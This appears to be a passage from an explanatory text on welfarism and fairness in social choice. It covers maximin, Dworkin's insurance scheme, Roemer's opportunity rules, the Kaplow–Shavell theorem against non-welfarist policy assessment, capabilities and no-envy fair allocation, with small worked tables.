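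Now suppose Rosa isn't disabled but has trained herself to enjoy only the finest bread. Maximin still gives her 100 loaves, which seems to reward her for being fussy. Or suppose Sam gets so much from a loaf because he has been poor all his life and has learned to be content with little. Maximin then leaves him with 25 loaves because he is so easily satisfied. The welfare numbers are the same in all three stories, so a welfarist must divide the bread the same way in each.

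The encyclopedia describes evidence of adaptation like Sam's. In a 2025 study by Senik and Prati, people kept saying that their lives had improved while their satisfaction scores stayed the same. A welfarist can reply that satisfaction was the wrong measure and that Sam's well-being is lower than he reports. Benicourt (2008), in *Amartya Sen's Misleading Conception of Utilitarianism*, similarly argues that Sen criticizes a widespread caricature rather than the doctrine that Mill and Sidgwick taught.

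The reply doesn't help with expensive tastes, because Rosa really is worse off without the finest bread. A welfarist could say that subsidising such tastes encourages more of them. That is true, but it leaves out what seems wrong with the subsidy.

### Responsibility

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin concluded that a society should equalise resources rather than welfare, and that people should bear the cost of their own tastes. For disabilities, he suggested asking how much insurance people would buy if they didn't know whether they would be disabled, and then taxing and compensating them accordingly.

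The economist John Roemer found a flaw in Dworkin's scheme in 1985. Suppose someone has an equal chance of turning out like the disabled Rosa or like Sam, and can divide the 125 loaves between the two possibilities in advance. To maximise expected utility, she would take 25 loaves if she is like Rosa and 100 if she is like Sam, because bread does her more good in the second case. The insurance market would therefore move bread away from disabled people, just as maximising the sum of utilities does. The scheme needs people to insure against being badly off, but maximising expected utility can lead them to do the opposite.

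Roemer's own proposal separates circumstances, such as family background, from effort. Inequality between people who make the same effort is unfair, while inequality due to effort is not. He takes the lowest utility at each level of effort and averages these figures. Dirk Van de gaer instead averages the utilities of people with the same background and looks at the lowest average. Under policy P or Q, four people might have these utilities:

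| Policy | Poor family, low effort | Poor family, high effort | Rich family, low effort | Rich family, high effort | Roemer's score | Van de gaer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Q | 2 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 4.5 | 6 |

Van de gaer's rule ranks Q above P because average prospects under Q are the same for both backgrounds. Roemer's ranks P above Q because, under Q, poor children who make little effort do far worse than rich children who make equally little. As long as we treat effort as a fixed fact about each person, both rules rank two states equally when everyone has the same utility in both. They depart from welfarism only by using facts about people other than their welfare.

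Blackorby and colleagues are not persuaded that opportunities matter in themselves. They observe that parents typically give their children opportunities, but that this doesn't mean opportunities are what the parents care about. The analogy explains why welfarists should value opportunity, but it doesn't show that someone who wasted good chances has as strong a claim to help as someone who never had any.

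### A theorem against fairness

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (2001) argued in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* that anyone who gives weight to something besides welfare must sometimes favour making everybody worse off. One of their examples is the principle that the punishment should fit the crime. Suppose an official adds up utilities and subtracts 3 points if punishments don't fit. The official would then choose fitting punishments even if other punishments made everyone better off by a total of 2 points.

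| State | Do punishments fit? | Utilities | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | Yes | (4, 7, 10) | 21 | 21 |
| y | No | (4, 7, 10) | 21 | 18 |
| z: as y, with more bread for all | No | (4.5, 7.5, 10.5) | 22.5 | 19.5 |

The official ranks x above z, although everyone is better off in z. The general proof follows the same steps:

1. If a score doesn't depend on utilities alone, some pair of states, x and y, has the same utilities but different scores. Call the one with the higher score x.
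2. Give everyone in y a little more of some good that they all want. Everyone is now better off than in x.
3. If the score is continuous, a small enough gift changes it only slightly, so x still scores higher.

A smaller penalty doesn't avoid the problem. With a penalty of 0.03 points, the official would still turn down a gain of 0.005 for each person.

In a 2004 reply to critics, Kaplow and Shavell listed the views they think anyone who accepts the Pareto principle must give up, including support for rewarding merit, treating equals equally in taxation, and judging policies by people's capabilities.

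### How the critics answer

The critics accept the proof but deny that it applies so broadly. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment on the original article, pointed out that the proof concerns a single society with fixed utility functions. Two societies could use different welfare functions for reasons unrelated to utility without either having to violate the Pareto principle. Kaplow and Shavell agreed, but thought this irrelevant to the ideas of fairness that people actually hold. That is true of the idea that punishment should fit the crime, but less true of Roemer's kind of fairness, which depends on who people are.

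Chang also rejects continuity. In *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), he suggests ranking states by welfare and using fairness only to break ties. On this ranking, x is above y, but z is above x however small the gift of bread, so the official never turns down a gain for everyone. But exact ties almost never happen, so fairness would hardly ever matter.

His main proposal gives fairness a larger role. It starts from a ranking by fairness and changes it only where the Pareto principle requires. In the example of the two men and the novel, ranking the outcomes by each man's wishes about his own reading puts "Lewd reads" first, "nobody" second and "Prude reads" last. But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so they waive their claims and "Prude reads" moves to the top.

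But suppose Lewd can't read the language the book is in. Prude then has nothing to gain by giving up his right, and "nobody" ranks above "Prude reads". The ranking of these two options therefore depends on whether a third is available, which violates independence. Kaplow and Shavell call this absurd, but Chang finds it natural because Prude gave up his right only in exchange for something. Independence is easier to give up here than in an election, since the value of a tradable right depends on what people could get for it.

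The critics' other answer concerns which preferences count. Kaplow and Shavell include people's taste for fairness in their utilities. If Tess cares enough about fitting punishments, she is worse off in z despite the extra bread, so the Pareto principle doesn't favour z. Chang notes that a single person who always prefers the fair outcome is enough to prevent any conflict. A conflict arises only when everyone, including the advocates of fairness, prefers the unfair state all things considered, and then it is hard to see whom the fair state would benefit. The Pareto principle is less compelling when people agree only because they are misinformed or have adapted to hardship.

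### Putting something else in the function

One can also keep W and change its inputs. Sen proposed using capabilities. A functioning is anything a person does or is, such as being well fed, and a capability set contains all the combinations of functionings open to that person. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Blackorby and colleagues note that if we can combine a person's functionings and capabilities into one index of "advantage", we can put each person's index into W and add them up or apply maximin as before.

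The weights in the index are hard to choose. Suppose it adds a health score to an income score, and a reform lowers everyone's health score from 6 to 4 and raises their income score from 4 to 7. The index rises from 10 to 11. But if everyone cares twice as much about health as about income, their own valuations fall from 16 to 15. The index then favors a reform that everyone considers worse for themselves, the same conflict Kaplow and Shavell identified. A defender of the index can reply that people sometimes undervalue what they lack, but then someone has to decide when to overrule them.

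Using each person's own weights creates a different problem. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that the Pigou–Dalton principle, applied to bundles of goods, conflicts with the Pareto principle when preferences differ. In the earlier example, a bottle of wine is worth one loaf to Rosa and three to Sam. The table gives each bundle's value to its owner, in loaves.

| Step | Rosa (loaves, bottles) | Value to Rosa | Sam (loaves, bottles) | Value to Sam |
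|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7, 6 | 13 | 3, 5 | 18 |
| Rosa, who has more of both, gives Sam a loaf | 6, 6 | 12 | 4, 5 | 19 |
| Each gets a bundle they like equally | 12, 0 | 12 | 13, 2 | 19 |
| Sam, who now has more of both, gives Rosa a bottle | 12, 1 | 13 | 13, 1 | 16 |

Each gift goes from the person with more of everything to the person with less, so each should be an improvement. The middle step is neutral. Yet Rosa ends up as well off as she started, and Sam ends up worse off.

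### Fair allocation

Economists who study fair allocation use people's own preferences but look at more than how satisfied each person is. One of their tests is whether anyone would prefer another person's bundle of goods to their own, which they call envy even if no feeling of envy is involved. If everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, nobody envies anybody, because each could have bought what the others bought.

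The no-envy test violates Pareto indifference. Suppose Rosa and Sam have ten loaves of bread and ten bottles of wine to share. If Rosa gets all the bread and Sam gets a third of the wine, each values their own share at ten loaves. The same is true if Rosa gets all the wine and Sam gets all the bread. Neither envies the other in the first case, but in the second Sam would much rather have Rosa's wine. A welfarist must rank the two divisions equally, because each person is equally well off in both.

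When people differ in earning power, there may be no efficient allocation without envy. According to the encyclopedia, this is because the no-envy test combines two principles. Under the compensation principle, people with the same tastes should end up equally well off whatever their skills. Under the reward principle, people with the same skills should get no special treatment because of their tastes.

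Suppose two people always work 40 hours a week and two always work 10. In each pair, one earns £20 an hour and the other £10. Fully compensating the low-paid person for the wage gap requires moving £200 a week between the two hard workers, but only £50 between the other two. The state then pays the two low-paid people different amounts, although they differ only in how much they like to work. Paying both £50 treats them alike, but leaves the low-paid hard worker £300 a week behind the high-paid one.

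Fleurbaey and Maniquet turn principles like these into complete rankings of allocations, often using egalitarian-equivalence, the idea behind the reference-bundle function. Such rankings can respect Pareto indifference, so Kaplow and Shavell's proof doesn't apply to them. They are not welfarist, because they use people's indifference curves and skills as well as their utility in the states being compared.

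Maximin applied to utilities can favour the largest possible grant to people with no earnings, whereas one of Fleurbaey and Maniquet's rankings favours the largest subsidies for people who work full time at the lowest wage. This ranking treats a low wage as bad luck and a short working week as a choice, which is fair to people who prefer leisure but not to those who can't find more work.
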